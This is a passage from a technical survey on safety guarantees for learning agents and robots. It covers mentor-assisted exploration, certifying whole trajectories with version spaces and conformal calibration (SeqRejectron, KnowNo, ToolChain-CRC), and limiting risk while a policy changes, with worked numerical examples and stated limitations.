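Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of asking goes to zero, but they do not show how fast. The method is computationally intractable except for very simple sets of models.

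### Golden handcuffs and rollouts

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026), a follow-up that supplies rates, describes a Bayesian agent whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but whose prior allows for a huge loss. Suppose that loss is 1,000 and the agent has learned to expect a reward of 0.9 per step. A new scheme could add at most 0.1 per step, so the agent rejects it if the chance of the permanent loss is above about 1 in 10,000. Experience makes the loss seem improbable in familiar situations but provides no evidence about new ones.

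When the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. A mentor also takes over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for periods that slowly lengthen. These random takeovers let the agent discover good strategies that it would otherwise have avoided as too risky. Over T steps, its regret against the best of several mentors is of the order of T raised to a power slightly above 2/3. Supervision is extensive at first, since with a discount factor of 0.9, the random takeovers alone would put a mentor in control for nearly a quarter of the first million steps.

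Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so, where "simple" means that a short program can detect it. Their safety bound is tighter than Cohen and Hutter's, which also depends on the complexity of the environment. The guarantee doesn't cover harm that only a long program can detect, or anything that even one careless mentor has already done.

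Cohen and Hutter's regret bound compares the agent with mentors who take over from the agent's current position. An agent in a trap could still satisfy this bound, so only the safety theorem protects against traps, as Plaut and colleagues also observe. The regret bound that Plaut and colleagues prove includes the state-based part of regret, so a learner that falls into a trap keeps accruing regret for the rest of the run.

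In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues study a different kind of help, in which the learner specifies a policy and receives sample trajectories showing what that policy would do. A good simulator might provide these. In a large class of environments with traps, the learner achieves regret of order √T with about log T simulated transitions. For a million steps, that is a regret of about 1,000 and about 14 simulated transitions, before constants. However, Plaut and colleagues point out that the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst case both regret and requests grow in proportion to T. The regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, which must be finite.

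| Result | Main assumptions | Reward guarantee | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Local generalization, exact distances, a known class that contains the mentor's policy | Within T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)) of the mentor | T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)) questions |
| Kosoy | Finitely many states, actions and hypotheses; a mentor who avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally | Within T^(3/4) of the best policy | T^(1/4) questions |
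| Cohen and Hutter | A countable set of models that contains the truth | At least the mentor's value in the limit | A probability of asking that goes to zero at an unknown rate |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | A countable set of models that contains the truth; real rewards never negative | Within about T^(2/3) of the best mentor, from the agent's own position | Random takeovers for about T^(2/3) steps, plus any that low predicted value triggers |
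| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | Finitely many states; sample trajectories on request | Within √T for a large class of environments | log T simulated transitions |

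## Can whole trajectories be certified instead of single steps?

Mentor-based algorithms bound total risk by adding up the harm each mistake can do. A designer who has recordings of complete trajectories can instead treat each trajectory as one unit and bound the share of trajectories that go wrong. The bound may then no longer depend on the horizon T. Researchers have done this with version spaces and conformal risk control, both of which originally dealt with single inputs.

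### Acting in an unfamiliar environment

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel and colleagues consider a learner that trains in one environment and acts in another. It receives two sets of recordings of the same expert:

- m labelled trajectories from the training environment, with the expert's states and actions
- n unlabelled trajectories from the test environment, with the states only

The transition probabilities can differ between the two environments in any way. A delivery robot might have full logs of its operator's drives in a dry city but only video of those in a snowy one. For self-driving cars, Goel and colleagues suggest dashcam footage, which shows where a driver went but not the steering commands.

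The learner has to produce a policy and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should do nearly as well as the expert until it stops. This extends PQ learning from single inputs to trajectories.

One could apply Rejectron, the PQ algorithm, separately at each of the T steps. Until its first mistake, the robot stays in the operator's states, which Rejectron's guarantee covers. If γ is the tolerance at each step, the union bound limits the chance of ever making an unrejected mistake in the test environment to 2Tγ. To keep that chance at ε, γ must be proportional to ε/T. The amount of data Rejectron needs grows with 1/γ², so the number of trajectories grows with T²/ε², and a run of 1,000 steps needs a million times as many trajectories as a single decision.

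### Stopping when a validator disagrees

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, avoids this factor by checking the whole course of a trajectory at once:

1. Find all policies in a class Π that match the expert's action in every labelled state. These form the version space.
2. Pick any one of them as the base policy.
3. Use the unlabelled trajectories to pick a small set of other policies from the version space, called validators.
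4. In deployment, follow the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action. At the first disagreement, stop for good.

Using the entire version space as validators would amount to El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy. The robot would always stop before departing from the expert's policy, because that policy is in the version space. But a large class contains many policies that fit the recordings and behave strangely elsewhere, and each extra validator can cause needless stops. The set of validators therefore has to be small but still catch departures from the expert's policy, which the algorithm does not know.

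A game shows why a small set of validators is enough. A challenger picks a rival policy from the version space, and a defender picks K validators. The challenger wins on a test trajectory if the rival disagrees with the base policy before any validator does. Suppose the defender knows the challenger's distribution over policies and draws the validators from it too. The rival and the validators are then K + 1 exchangeable draws, and at most one of them can be strictly the first to disagree. The challenger therefore wins with probability at most 1/(K + 1).

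The defender does not know these probabilities but does not need to. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there is a random way of picking K validators that limits how often the base policy departs from any rival before the stop to at most 1/(K + 1) of the recorded test trajectories, on average. The expert's policy is one of the possible rivals, so with 31 validators the base policy would depart from the expert before the stop on at most 1 in 32 of those trajectories, on average. This bound does not depend on the horizon, the number of states or the size of the class.

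Any one set of validators could be an unlucky draw, so SeqRejectron draws several sets and uses them all. It finds the right probabilities by playing the game repeatedly. For large classes, Goel and colleagues reduce each round to multiple-instance learning, a known learning problem, so the method is only as fast as the available solver for that problem.

### How many trajectories the theorem requires

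For deterministic policies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

stopping rate in the training environment ≤ 2Z/m

extra cost in the test environment ≤ C_max · (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

where Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ · ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) · ln|Π| + ln(5/δ)

Here C_max is the highest possible total cost of a trajectory, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A lower η means more validators. The formula leaves out a computational error that further rounds of the game can make as small as desired. T matters only if longer runs can have a higher total cost or need a larger class of policies, as in the horizon-free results for behaviour cloning.

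With ln|Π| = 100 (about 10⁴³ policies), 95% confidence and a million trajectories of each kind, the best η is about 0.065. SeqRejectron then draws seven sets of 31 validators, and Z is about 21,800. The robot stops in at most 4.4% of runs in the training environment, and its extra cost in the test environment is at most 18% of C_max.

The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of data. Its last column gives the limit for behaviour cloning, ln(|Π|/δ)/m, which applies if the environment does not change.

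| Trajectories of each kind | Validators, at most | Stopping rate in training | Extra cost as a share of C_max | Extra cost with no change in environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 | 14% | 59% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 217 | 4.4% | 18% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 686 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| 100 million | 2,163 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.0001% |

Allowing for an arbitrary change in the environment carries a large penalty. Ten times as much data reduces this penalty only by a factor of about three, and a known lower bound for PQ learning implies that no method can improve on this rate.

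The theorem covers catastrophes if a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, which makes C_max equal to 1. With a million trajectories, the robot's risk of catastrophe before it stops is at most 18 percentage points higher than the expert's, whether a trajectory has 1,000 steps or 100,000. Few owners would accept a margin that large. Lowering it to 1 percentage point takes about 330 million unlabelled trajectories.

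The real risk may be much lower than the proven limit. The proof limits the chance that the robot departs from the expert at all before stopping, and it assigns the maximum loss to every departure, even a harmless one such as passing a lamp post on the other side.

### Random experts and imperfect policy classes

A single disagreement is too crude a test if the expert sometimes chooses at random. Two policies may then differ slightly at every step without ever differing sharply. For such policies, SeqRejectron adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the base policy and each validator along the trajectory:

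d² = 1 − Σ √(p(a) · q(a))

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a. The robot stops when the total for any validator exceeds a threshold θ. If one policy turns left 60% of the time and the other 50%, each step adds about 0.005, and the total passes 0.5 at the 99th step. Two deterministic policies that disagree add 1 at once.

This requires much more data. In Goel and colleagues' bound, the number of labelled trajectories needed to bring both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of C_max, down to ε grows as 1/ε⁵, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic policies. They also prove that any learner whose base policy comes from the class needs at least on the order of 1/ε³, even for a single step. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the data requirement by at least 1,000, and by 100,000 under the upper bound.

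Realizability matters here too. If even the best policy in the class departs from the expert in a fraction Δ of trajectories, a modified algorithm has an error of about √Δ that more data cannot remove. With Δ = 1%, that is about 10%, ignoring constants. The modified algorithm also covers the case where the recordings in the two environments come from different experts, as long as one policy in the class can imitate both.

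Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated spacecraft that learned to land in still air and then had to land in a crosswind. With 30 trajectories of each kind and three validators, it almost never handed over control in still air but did so reliably in the wind. However, they chose the validators by a heuristic and set the threshold θ to 2. The theorem limits the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories to 3(θ + η), which is at least 6 at that threshold. Since the distance can never exceed 1, this bound rules nothing out. The experiment shows that disagreement between policies can be a useful warning, but the theorem's guarantee did not apply to the experiment.

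### Leaving the expert a situation that can be saved

The extra cost in the theorem is stopped regret, which is the learner's cost before the stop minus the cost the expert would have incurred before the same rule stopped the expert. It excludes any costs after stopping.

If the car in the earlier example hands over control after waiting one second too long to brake for a pedestrian, its stopped cost is zero because it has not yet caused harm. But the driver can no longer stop in time. Goel and colleagues therefore also define switched regret, in which the expert takes over at the stop and the cost of the entire trajectory counts, including the collision.

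For deterministic policies, the 18% limit also covers switched regret. If the learner matches the expert until the stop, the expert takes over in a state it would have reached anyway, so the whole trajectory is the one the expert would have produced alone. For random policies, Goel and colleagues prove a separate bound on switched regret. If the expert's expected cost depends little on its own random choices, this bound is better than their bound on stopped regret, and the data requirement falls to the unavoidable 1/ε³. They find this surprising because switched regret is the more demanding standard, and they leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

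Switched regret assumes that the expert takes over instantly and performs as well as in the recordings. Both kinds of regret measure the robot only against the expert, so if the expert causes a catastrophe in 5% of test trajectories, a robot with a regret of 18% may cause one in 23% of them.

The theorem does not limit how often the robot stops in the test environment either. A robot that stops at the first snowflake has no regret. A limit is possible if the expert's trajectories look similar in both environments. With d for the total variation distance between their distributions, the stopping rate in the test environment is at most

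Z/m + d + (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

In the example with a million trajectories, this is about 20% plus d. The last part has no counterpart in one-step PQ learning and arises because the robot's own mistakes can take it to states where it then stops. In a city where every street is under snow, d could be close to 1, and the bound would be useless. If stopping is also dangerous, the total risk is then unknown.

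### KnowNo: one score for a whole task

If future runs resemble past ones, certification needs far less data. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that makes this assumption, for robots that plan with a language model. At each step, the model proposes up to four actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. If exactly one option reaches a threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

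Calibrating the threshold on single steps would not cover a whole task, because each action affects the next situation. Ren and colleagues instead score each calibration task by the lowest probability the model assigned to the right option at any step. If a threshold is no higher than that score, the right option's probability meets it at every step of the task.

Suppose the scores for nine calibration tasks are 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.30 and 0.12. If the tasks are exchangeable, a tenth task is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking, so it scores at least 0.30 with a probability of at least 80%. If the threshold is set at 0.30, the right option meets it at every step in at least 80% of tasks. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might give the plastic bowl 0.52 and the metal bowl 0.41. Both meet the threshold, so it asks which one to use.

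The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues also give a stricter guarantee that holds for the particular set used. With their 400 tasks, they need to calibrate for a success rate of about 89% to be 99% sure of getting 85%. Labelling 400 multi-step tasks took about four hours.

A real robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, it completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help in 92% of trials and at 58% of steps. With an uncalibrated threshold that gave similar success, it asked questions in every trial and at 72% of steps.

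A success rate of 75% is far too low if failure means catastrophe. To guarantee a failure rate of 1%, KnowNo needs at least 99 calibration tasks if the guarantee only has to hold on average over calibration sets, and about 300 if it has to hold for a particular set with 95% confidence. With so few tasks, the threshold has to be as low as the lowest score in the set, so one very hard task can make the robot ask for help almost everywhere. SeqRejectron would need hundreds of millions of trajectories for the same 1%. KnowNo needs far fewer because it assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks.

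Asking for help does not undermine the guarantee, because the calibration data were built on the assumption that every earlier action was right. As long as the prediction set has contained the right option at every step, the robot has either picked that option without help or gotten it from the person, so the run stays on a path like those in the calibration set. The same argument shows why SeqRejectron's robot stays in states the expert would visit. The argument fails if the person answers wrongly, if the text description omits an object that matters, or if the robot cannot carry out the action.

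### Robots that cannot do what they choose

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this last problem. The robot samples ten possible action sequences and uses a learned model of the world to predict where each would lead. A vision-language model then describes the results in words and chooses among them or answers "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over the controls and the robot learns from the correction.

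They calibrate on whole tasks, as Ren and colleagues do, but require the method to keep every acceptable option. In a task where a real robot placed a cup in one of two bins, people controlled the robot for 6% of steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered the request. The method met its 85% calibration target on 40 test cases per task, but a sample of that size leaves an uncertainty of about 11 percentage points either way. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate, so it would not hold if the world model failed to predict a drop.

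*CoFineLLM* (2025) also calibrates its robot planner on whole sequences of prompts and correct actions. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, extend the approach to agents that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, where routes vary in length and the available actions change at every step. Each calibration route again contributes only its worst step. They compared this with ordinary calibration, which pools steps from all routes. The results for one agent, DUET, in buildings it had not seen before were:

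| Target | Steps with the right action in view, pooled steps | Same, one score per route | Average number of actions in view, pooled | Same, one score per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 97% | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 73% | 94% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| 70% | 61% | 90% | 1.0 | 5.2 |

These figures are shares of steps, but the theorem concerns a stricter event, that the right action stays among the candidate actions at every step of the route. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the average rate of this event was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In unfamiliar buildings, the rate fell below the target for five of the six combinations of agent and dataset.

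In a simulation, the agent asked for help whenever too many actions were in view. Its success rate rose from 71% without help to 91% when it asked at 32% of steps. But Feliren and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not cover the assisted runs, because help takes the agent to places it would not have reached alone.

### Agents that use software tools

The same counting argument works for language models that write long chains of reasoning. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) treats a problem and the model's complete output as one unit. With 300 calibration problems and a limit of 6.5% on wrong submissions, the rule accepts at most 18 wrong calibration answers. The expected rate of wrong submissions on a new problem is then at most 19/301, or 6.3%, however weak the model is.

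An agent that searches documents and calls tools can also fail before it writes an answer. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) asks how separate checks at each stage could control the risk of a complete procedure. Opoku and Banahene avoid the question by calibrating on the complete run. Their method, ToolChain-CRC, gives each step a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into

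S = 1 − (1 − S₁) · (1 − S₂) · … · (1 − S_T)

The method accepts a run if S is at most a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains, searches again or calls a person. It chooses λ by conformal risk control, with a limit of α on the expected loss. The loss is 1 for each calibration run that would be accepted at λ but that an audit found to have failed, and 0 otherwise. If runs are exchangeable, the chance that the next run is both accepted and a failure is then at most α, apart from a small error from trying only a finite list of thresholds.

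Opoku and Banahene tested this on a program that retrieved passages from a public question-answering dataset and sometimes used a counting tool. Halfway through the test, they made retrieval harder and added more tool tasks. The target failure rate was 8%. After the change, a rule that looked only at the final answer let through failures in 35.5% of runs, and a rule calibrated on complete runs from before the change let them through in 22.9%. The full method, which gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones, let them through in 5.5%.

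It did so by intervening in 86.4% of runs. The 5.5% is a share of all runs, so among the 13.6% that the system accepted, about 40% failed. A user who sees only accepted answers would find this a poor safeguard, even though it meets the target.

A separate theorem for the weighted version limits risk to α + L · W, where W is the distance between the current runs and the weighted calibration runs, and L is how quickly risk can change with that distance. Neither W nor L is known in practice. When Opoku and Banahene estimated them for another test, the typical safety margin, which also allows for sampling error, was 67.5 percentage points. The observed risk was only 0.3%, but the system intervened in 97.7% of runs.

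For irreversible actions, the timing of the check also matters. Rejecting a finished run can keep a wrong answer from the user, but it cannot recover money the agent has already sent. Since S never falls as a run continues, the agent can stop as soon as S exceeds λ. This helps only if each step is scored before it takes effect, so a score based on the tool's output comes too late. ToolChain-CRC also includes an alarm that can end a run early. Its theorem limits the chance of a false alarm, but not the chance that the alarm fails to go off before a disaster.

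How failure is defined can also hide rare but serious harm. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives the example of a tool call with several fields, where the average error can be within its limit while errors in the recipient or account field are well above theirs. Its method therefore calibrates each type of field separately.

### What has to stay the same between runs

Conformal calibration allows a robot's actions to affect its later inputs, as long as they do so in the same way in past and future runs. A complete run is one draw from a process made up of the starting conditions, the environment, the policy and the fallback. If a left turn leads to a kerb and a right turn to a crossing, the calibration data contains both types of run in the proportions that this process produces. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the calibration uses one number per run.

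Changing the policy or the environment changes the process that generates the runs. Suppose a retrained robot turns left in half its runs, when the old one did so in 1 run in 100. If left turns are riskier, the old runs understate the danger, and the old scores can't be used to detect this. Yuan and colleagues therefore recalibrate after their robot has learned from corrections. SeqRejectron is less sensitive to retraining because its recordings are of the expert, not the learner. A new base policy needs new validators, but the recordings go out of date only if the environment changes again.

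The threshold can also change the process, because if the delivery robot hands over more often and then resumes control, it encounters states that are missing from the recordings. SeqRejectron avoids this by stopping for good, KnowNo by having a person put the run back on a calibrated path, and the basic form of ToolChain-CRC by deciding only once a run is complete. None of these conditions holds for a robot that hands over 100 times per deployment to people who each drive a little differently.

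Even if the process doesn't change, the guarantee is an average over runs, so a 2% limit can hold when the robot always crashes at the one site in 50 with glass doors. An owner who wants protection at that site has to calibrate on runs from there.

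## Can a risk limit hold while the policy changes?

A certificate for whole trajectories applies only to the policy that produced the calibration runs, and a robot that keeps learning changes its policy with every update. Collecting new calibration runs after each update would mean running the robot before its risk is known. Several methods therefore use data from earlier policies to limit the risk of the next one.

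### When the data determine the policy

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this situation feedback covariate shift. Their main example is protein design:

1. An engineer measures the fitness of some proteins, which are independent draws from one distribution.
2. A model trained on these measurements proposes new proteins that it predicts to be fitter.
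3. The engineer measures the new proteins. The relation between a protein's sequence and its fitness is a fact of nature, so it has not changed.

As in ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs come from a different distribution. Here they also partly depend on the existing data, which are used to choose the policy, whereas in ordinary covariate shift they are independent of those data. If the process repeats, data collected under past policies determine the next policy, which determines the next data.

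This dependence can bias the risk estimate downwards. Suppose a designer has 20 candidate policies, each of which fails in 10% of runs, and the limit is 5%. The designer tests each on 100 separate runs and accepts any with at most five failures. Each test is unbiased, and a single candidate has only a 6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 69%. In that case, the designer would deploy a policy with twice the permitted risk.

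Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Each estimate is right on average, but the best-looking one probably errs in the favourable direction. Reweighting old data for each candidate doesn't remove the problem. The boldest policies differ most from the one that produced the data, so their risk estimates are the noisiest and the most likely to be far too low.

### Conformal policy control

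Prinster and colleagues designed conformal policy control to make this choice without the bias. It starts from a safe policy π₀, such as a verified backup controller, whose risk is already within the limit α. A second policy, π₁, performs better but may be dangerous. Between them lies a range of compromises, which take action a in context x with probability proportional to

min(π₁(a | x), c · π₀(a | x))

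The number c caps the likelihood ratio, which is the action's probability under π₁ divided by its probability under π₀. With a very low cap the compromise is the same as the safe policy, and with a very high one it is the same as π₁. Nobody knows how the world will respond to each action, but the designer can compute exactly how often each compromise would take it. The method works as follows:

1. Record the safe policy's actions and the resulting losses, each between 0 and B.
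2. Start with a cap so low that the compromise equals the safe policy.
3. Weight each recorded loss by the action's probability under the compromise divided by its probability under the safe policy. Add one imaginary observation with the worst loss, B, and the largest possible weight, and take the weighted average.
4. If the average is at most α, raise the cap slightly and return to step 3. Otherwise, stop and use the last cap that passed.

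Suppose the delivery robot can take either the pavement or a shortcut. The safe policy took the pavement 900 times with 9 failures, and the shortcut 100 times with 10 failures. The optimized policy would take the shortcut 80% of the time. Each shortcut on record therefore counts 0.8/0.1 = 8 times, and each pavement trip 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 times. The estimated risk is

(10 · 8 + 9 · 0.22) / 1,000 ≈ 8.2%

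The weight of 8 makes this estimate sensitive to a few failures. Two more on the shortcut would have raised it by 1.6 percentage points. The table shows some of the trade-offs.

| Cap c | Share of shortcuts | Estimated risk | With the imaginary observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 8 | 80% | 8.2% | 8.9% |

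With a 5% limit, a search in small steps ends at a cap of about 1.34, where the robot takes the shortcut 40% of the time. The search moves from cautious to bold policies and stops at the first failure, so it cannot pick a bold policy that looks safe by luck after a more cautious one has failed.

The robot carries out the chosen policy by rejection sampling. It draws proposals from the safe policy until it accepts one. It accepts every shortcut but only 17% of pavement trips, so 40% of accepted proposals are shortcuts. This takes about four proposals per decision, and the robot acts only on the accepted one. The owner can later choose a different limit without retraining either policy.

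### What the theorem requires

Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · s

where s measures how unstable the cap is. It is the average relative difference between the caps that result from leaving out different single observations. If B = 1, α = 5% and s = 1%, the bound is 5.95%. The proof also needs the chosen policy to change smoothly with the control parameter. Capping the likelihood ratio ensures this, so the designer doesn't have to assume anything about how smoothly the environment behaves.

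The theorem requires that the safe policy is in fact safe and that every action is possible under all the policies. If the safe policy never takes the shortcut, its data contain no examples of the shortcut to reweight. The theorem also requires exact weights. After several policy updates, calculating them involves every order in which the observations could have occurred, and twenty observations have 2.4 quintillion possible orders. The practical version instead treats the past policies as one mixture, an approximation the theorem does not cover.

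The robot's record shows that the shortcut is dangerous only because the safe policy failed there ten times, and relying on such evidence is a problem when the failures are catastrophes. If the record contains no failures, the imaginary observation alone determines the estimate, which is w/(n + w), where n is the number of observations and w is the largest weight. With w = 4, certifying the delivery robot's target of 1.1 catastrophes in 100,000 decisions takes about 360,000 decisions without a catastrophe.

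### Tests on medical answers, data selection and sequence design

Only two of the three main experiments test policy control. The other keeps the policy fixed and tests a threshold for deleting doubtful claims from medical answers by OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. The loss, which is the share of kept claims that are false, can rise or fall as the threshold rises. Over 25 random splits of the data, a generalized form of conformal risk control kept average loss at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

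In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to add to its training data. Prinster and colleagues used three datasets, on robot-arm motion, aerofoil noise and healthcare use, and added an artificial constraint that up to 20% of the choices could violate. Their method stayed within this limit on all three datasets while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of a learner with no limit.

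In the third experiment, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic version of protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. The method kept this share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

Limits of 20% or 60% are reasonable when a violation means one failed trial. These results show that the method can track a limit through several rounds of learning, but they provide little evidence about limits thousands of times stricter, where failures are too rare to appear in the data.

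### From average risk to high probability

Like other conformal limits on expected loss, this one is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still lead to a policy well above it. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, set a different goal, which is that in each round

Pr(risk of the chosen policy > α) ≤ δ

The method requires a finite list of candidate policies and a fallback policy with a known risk of at most α. It estimates every candidate's risk, adds the same safety margin to each estimate, and considers only candidates whose total is at most α. If none qualifies, it deploys the fallback.

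The margin has to cover the largest underestimate on the list. A separate margin for each candidate would leave the selection problem unsolved, as with the 20 policies above. The size of the largest underestimate is unknown, so the method simulates it. It multiplies each observation's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, adds up the products for each candidate, and records the largest sum. After many repetitions, it uses as the margin the value that only a fraction δ of the recorded sums exceed.

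Guo and colleagues also approximate the exact weights more closely. They make a table with a row for each policy and a column for each observation. Each cell contains the probability that the row's policy would have taken the action in that observation. They then rescale the rows and columns in turn until every row and column adds up to 1. The last row gives the weights for the new policy.

| Test | What the limit applies to | α | δ |
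|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Share of cancers missed | 4% | 10% |
| Stock investment | Chance of choosing the worst investment | 10% | 10% |
| SafetyBench, a set of safety questions | Error rate among questions answered | 10% | 20% |

The method met its target in all three tests and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. The SafetyBench test comes closest to selective classification, since the system controls its selective risk by declining to answer. But Guo and colleagues fixed the sequence of models for that test in advance, so the data influenced later policies only in the other two tests.

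The guarantee is asymptotic. As the number of rounds goes to infinity, the chance of choosing a policy that exceeds the risk limit falls to δ or less, but the theorem gives no bound for any particular round. Early rounds have the least data, and a catastrophe in one of them is permanent. In the cancer test, learning started with 50 cases and added 20 per round. The good results there are evidence about that task, but they don't guarantee safety in the first rounds of another.

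Even if the guarantee held from the start, it would limit catastrophes no more tightly than a limit on the average would. A policy above the limit can have any risk up to 100%, so with α and δ both at 5%, the chance of a catastrophe in one round could be as high as 0.95 · 5% + 5%, or 9.75%.

### A margin for the distance between policies

Reweighting requires the old and new policies to take the same actions with different probabilities. Many controllers are deterministic, so the old policy may never have taken the new policy's action. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a margin that depends on how much the policy has changed.

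These controllers use an imperfect model of the robot's motion and choose actions that are safe even if the model is wrong by up to r. As in other calibration on whole trajectories, one can record the largest model error in each of many trajectories and set r to a high quantile, q, of those errors. But changing r changes the controller, which then visits different states, where the model may be less accurate.

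A margin calibrated on safe runs can make a controller unsafe. In one example, a controller must keep a number above zero, but its model reverses the effect of every command. During calibration, a constant command pushes the number up, so every run is safe. The controller then adds a margin for the measured model errors, but because the model is backwards, the margin makes it choose commands that push the number down. Under the example's conditions, it leaves the safe region with probability 1.

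The remedy is to choose the next margin so that

r_next ≥ q + k · (largest difference between the old and new policies' actions in any state)

where k limits how much a change in actions can increase the model error over a run. The new policy depends on r_next, so r_next appears on both sides. If changing the margin by one unit moves the right-hand side by at most 0.3, a current margin of 1.0 and a measured q of 0.8 give a next margin of about 0.85. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the next policy then stays safe for its whole run with probability at least 1 − α. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), by the same researchers, had already used this idea to widen the safety zone around a planned path before deploying each updated policy.

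This guarantee holds for a finite amount of data and covers complete trajectories, including changes in the states visited. But it requires a limit on how abruptly the true motion can change, even though that motion is unknown. The constant k also grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the margin required for a long deployment may leave the robot with no permitted action.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 obstacles. The model error was supposed to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. It did so in 66.8% of runs with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration but no extra margin, and 99.8% with their method, which uses both. The extra margin restored the bound on model error, but the experiment doesn't show that it prevents accidents, because all three controllers avoided every collision.

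### Adjusting after each error

Online conformal methods need neither a known likelihood ratio nor a model of motion. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a single setting λ, where higher values mean bolder decisions, and update it after every step:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ε − ℓₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the latest loss, between 0 and 1, ε is the target for the average loss, and η is the size of the adjustments. The system becomes more cautious after a loss above the target and less cautious after a loss below it.

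The inputs can follow any pattern, even one that an adversary chooses, but the decisions must be "eventually safe". This means that there is some setting λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. A robot may be unable to turn away from a crowd at once, for example, but able to do so within K steps. The average loss after t steps is then at most

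ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

The proof adds up all the updates to show that total loss can exceed εt only to the extent that λ has fallen. λ cannot fall far below λ_safe because the losses then become small enough that λ stops falling.

Suppose ε = 1%, K = 10 and (λ₁ − λ_safe)/η = 10. The bound then allows 0.01t + 20 errors in t steps, or 30 in 1,000 steps. It also allows an error at each of the first 20 steps. A robot that wrecked itself at the first step and recorded no further losses would have an average loss of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, well within the target.

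If every step after the wreck counted as a loss, the average loss would reflect the damage, but the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem assumes that decisions are eventually safe, and no setting of λ could bring a wrecked robot's losses back down within K steps. This assumption excludes traps, as ergodicity does in the theory of exploration.

A robot can keep a safe distance on average and still hit someone. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The robot had to stay at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average. With small adjustments to λ, it averaged 3.3 metres but still hit someone, while with larger adjustments it had no collisions. In another simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt with a limit of 5% on failed grasps. Controlling the average is appropriate in that case because a missed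 item does no lasting harm.

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) apply the same assumption to a simulated car that switches from a fast policy to a safe one when its predictions become uncertain. Each run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision. The average run lasted 38.7 seconds with switching and 33.6 seconds with the fast policy alone. At higher speeds than in training, the averages were 34.9 and 13.3 seconds. Some runs with switching still ended in a collision. The formal guarantee is only that the car's predictions of its distance from other vehicles are accurate enough 90% of the time in the long run.

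### Limits that start afresh each round

Conformal policy control limits the risk in each round, so the risk adds up over rounds. With a limit of 5% per round, the union bound on the total risk reaches 100% after 20 rounds. If the rounds are independent and each carries the full 5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 rounds is 64%. To keep the total over 20 rounds at 5%, the owner would have to set the limit at 0.25% per round, and the safe policy would have to meet that stricter limit too.

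If a round is a single decision, the risks add up over a deployment just as they do under a one-step guarantee.

### Changed actions and changed states

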